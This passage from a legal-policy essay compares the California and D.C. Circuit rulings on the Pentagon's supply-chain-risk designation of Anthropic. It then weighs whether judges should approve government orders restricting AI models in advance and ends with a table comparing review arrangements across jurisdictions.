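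On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and should have given the company a hearing first. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's main security argument had been that Anthropic could secretly access its software after delivery, but by the time she ruled, the government had backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

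Lin also compared the government's claims with its behaviour. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. The Pentagon was still negotiating a contract immediately after the ban. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin also cited the government's talks about using Mythos.

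The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Its ruling differs from the California one partly because the statutes differ. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case also covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could use the majority's reading against any contractor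 whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

The two courts also disagreed on the constitutional claims. Lin found no urgency that justified imposing the ban without a prior hearing, while the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the Pentagon needed to act quickly. Lin found retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and so had acted because of the contract dispute.

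The D.C. Circuit's approach matters more for future restriction orders, because Legion sued in Washington and Lieu's bill would send appeals straight to that court. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Even on an expedited timetable, Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling.

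A court might defer less to the government on an order that takes a model away from the public, because the harm would extend far beyond one company and the government could not say it was only choosing its own supplier. For now, both rulings stand. Lin's injunction is permanent, but the other designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

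### What a judge's approval would cost and prevent

About a day passed between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter, long enough for a duty judge to read a short application. Speed, the usual reason for leaving judges out, is a much better argument when a model is attacking hospitals and waiting even an hour could be too long.

An emergency power that expires would deal with both situations. American surveillance law lets the Attorney General begin some wiretaps immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation allows 48 hours. If officials miss the deadline or the judge refuses, the measure ends.

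This differs from ordinary later review mainly in who has to go to court, and for AI that may matter more than the timing. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but not Commerce. The Next Web reports that, while Legion's case was under way, Anthropic told reporters it was "grateful to the administration". A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may decide not to sue even if it would win, and then no court examines the order.

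Secret evidence is a difficulty, but courts have ways of handling it. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists *Ralls* among its main authorities. In Britain, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the secret file and argue for a company that isn't allowed to see it. But the advocate generally can't discuss the file with the company's engineers, who may be the only people able to explain why the evidence is wrong.

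Judges also know less about AI than the agencies do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing in Washington, and that she and Katsas seemed to see its unpredictability as a reason to accept the Pentagon's fears. That reasoning would support an order against almost any advanced model. Lin could still see that the government had abandoned its main argument without understanding the inside of a neural network. A judge can often catch a mistake by asking what the government tested, who checked the result and whether other models did the same. In June, those questions would have led directly to Anthropic's claim that less capable models could match Fable.

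Prior approval is a weak check when the judge hears only from the government, because the judge will usually agree. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected very few applications in its first three decades. Approval could make a bad order look better than it is, so the developer would still need a full hearing soon afterwards.

Favouritism is harder to detect than error. According to SAN, officials approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one at a time. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises Commerce for negotiating Anthropic's terms in private, which left no guidance for the next company. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the administration had still not published its framework for new models. A court can compare how an agency treated two companies only if it knows what standard the agency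 applied. Requiring a judge's approval would force officials to write down their reasons before they knew whether anyone would object.

The strongest argument for acting before a judge rules is that some harm, such as the release of weights or a death in a hospital attack, is permanent. A suspension of a few days is usually reversible, though Legion said in its complaint that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors, and American law rarely makes the government pay for such losses. This argument weakens as the suspension continues and customers move elsewhere. An order to delete weights should need a judge's approval from the start, because a court that reviewed it later could not restore them.

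A judge's involvement would also make an order easier to enforce abroad. Under the EU's arrest-warrant test, a warrant from an issuer that answers to ministers can still qualify if a court approves it.

### The arrangements compared

| Issuer | Prior approval by a judge | Immediate effect | Reviewing body | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, by is-informed letter | None | Yes | Federal courts, mainly for constitutional and *ultra vires* claims | The developer; customers who can prove an injury; foreigners abroad only with difficulty |
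| Pentagon, by the supply-chain designation upheld in Washington | None | Yes, if the Pentagon finds urgency | D.C. Circuit | The designated company |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | None | Yes, unless the court suspends the decision | General Court, then the Court of Justice | The developer; others only if the decision concerns them directly and individually |
| UN Security Council, through an EU regulation | None | Once the EU regulation is in force | EU courts, which review only the regulation | People and companies that the regulation names |
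| Ofcom, by business disruption measure | Required | Only once the court makes the order | Higher courts | The service and the companies the order commands, by appeal |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, in an urgent application | Required | Only once the High Court makes the order | Higher courts | The company, by appeal |
| A licensing body bound by *Freedman* | None for a short hold; required for anything longer | Yes, for a short fixed period | The court to which the licensing body must apply | The licensing body has to start the case |
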